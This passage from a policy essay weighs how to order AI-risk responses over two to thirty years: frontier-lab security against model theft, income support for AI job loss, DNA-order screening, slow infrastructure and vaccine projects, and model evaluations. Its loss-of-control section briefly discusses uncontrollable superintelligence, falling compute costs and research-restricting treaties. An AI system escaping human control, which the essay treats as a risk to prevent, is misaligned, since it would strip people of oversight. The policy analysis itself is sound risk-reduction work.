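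Theft of a frontier model is an exception, because a developer cannot recover the stolen copy the way a bank can restore its systems after an attack. Security at the laboratories is therefore preventive and as urgent as limits on dangerous training, although it looks like ordinary cyber defence.

Preventing job loss would mean keeping useful AI out of workplaces, which would be expensive and would make everyone else poorer. Money can undo much of the harm. Bernardi and colleagues observe that people who lose their jobs to AI could in principle receive more than they used to earn.

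There is little sign of mass job loss yet. A 2026 post on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, found that employment hadn't been significantly disrupted. Governments can also act faster on job loss than on most of these problems. In 2020, the United States sent its first pandemic payments less than three weeks after the president signed the law. Over ten or thirty years, the hard part is funding, because a state that relies on wage taxes loses revenue just as more people need support.

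Job loss also affects the other three rows, because it is what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a *risk factor*, a condition that weakens many defences at once. Unemployment could bring down a government that had signed an AI treaty, or leave it too poor to pay for disease monitoring. Even a planner who cares only about extinction therefore has a reason to design income support well.

**Loss of control.** At two and ten years, prevention can concentrate on the frontier, where only a few developers have enough chips to build superintelligence. At thirty years, it is no longer safe to assume that so few will have enough. Once somebody knows how to build superintelligence, the computing power needed to build it again can fall. If it falls 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace by Tadepalli's estimate, a training run that costs $10 billion will cost about $1 million ten years later, even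 if chips don't improve.

A treaty that restricts research would slow this decline, which is why MIRI's draft agreement covers algorithms as well as chips. But a ban that has to last thirty years would face the problem in Toner's story about uranium, with more to inspect every year. Prevention needs to last until researchers can build AI that people can control, or until trusted AI systems can defend against uncontrolled ones, so a long window is valuable mostly because of the research people do in it.

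### What to start first

Someone who expects to have one to three decades, but isn't sure, should sort projects by how long they take as well as by importance. Some quick measures need to start now in case there is less time than expected, and so do the slowest projects, because the time available may be barely enough to finish them.

Security at the leading laboratories and the legal power to halt a dangerous training run should come first. Christiano estimated that the security repairs would take six to twelve months, and a model stolen before they are finished could make much of the later work pointless. DNA-order screening can start in the same year. It restricts very little legitimate research and also helps against pathogens made without AI.

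The slow projects should begin at the same time with smaller budgets:

- verification equipment and the training of inspectors
- vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses
- clean air in hospitals, schools and other crowded buildings
- replacement of the oldest control systems in power and water networks
- alignment research whose results other laboratories can check

Each of these takes five years or more, and last-minute spending can't shorten all of them. A government that waits until 2033 to order new grid equipment could easily be competing with every other government for it.

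Good tests of new models also deserve early funding, because they show which buffers have begun, that is, which dangerous abilities exist but are still expensive to use. If a test finds that a model has become much better at planning biological work, officials can move funds from power grids to masks and vaccines before that ability becomes cheap, instead of learning about it from an attack.

The research institute RAND recommends something close to this for the United States. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its strategy as spending money now to keep options open, because nobody knows which policy will turn out best. The strategy includes technology to verify possible agreements, preparation for economic disruption, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. A government that keeps every option open risks spreading its effort too thinly to finish any project. Ministers can guard against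 that by setting a date by which each project has to work, and moving the money if it doesn't.

Retraining programmes for particular occupations are a poor investment today and can wait, because nobody knows which jobs will disappear first or what will replace them. A legislature could instead pass a short law that starts payments automatically if unemployment rises above a set level. The law would cost almost nothing until then, and officials would have one less urgent task in a year when they may have several others.
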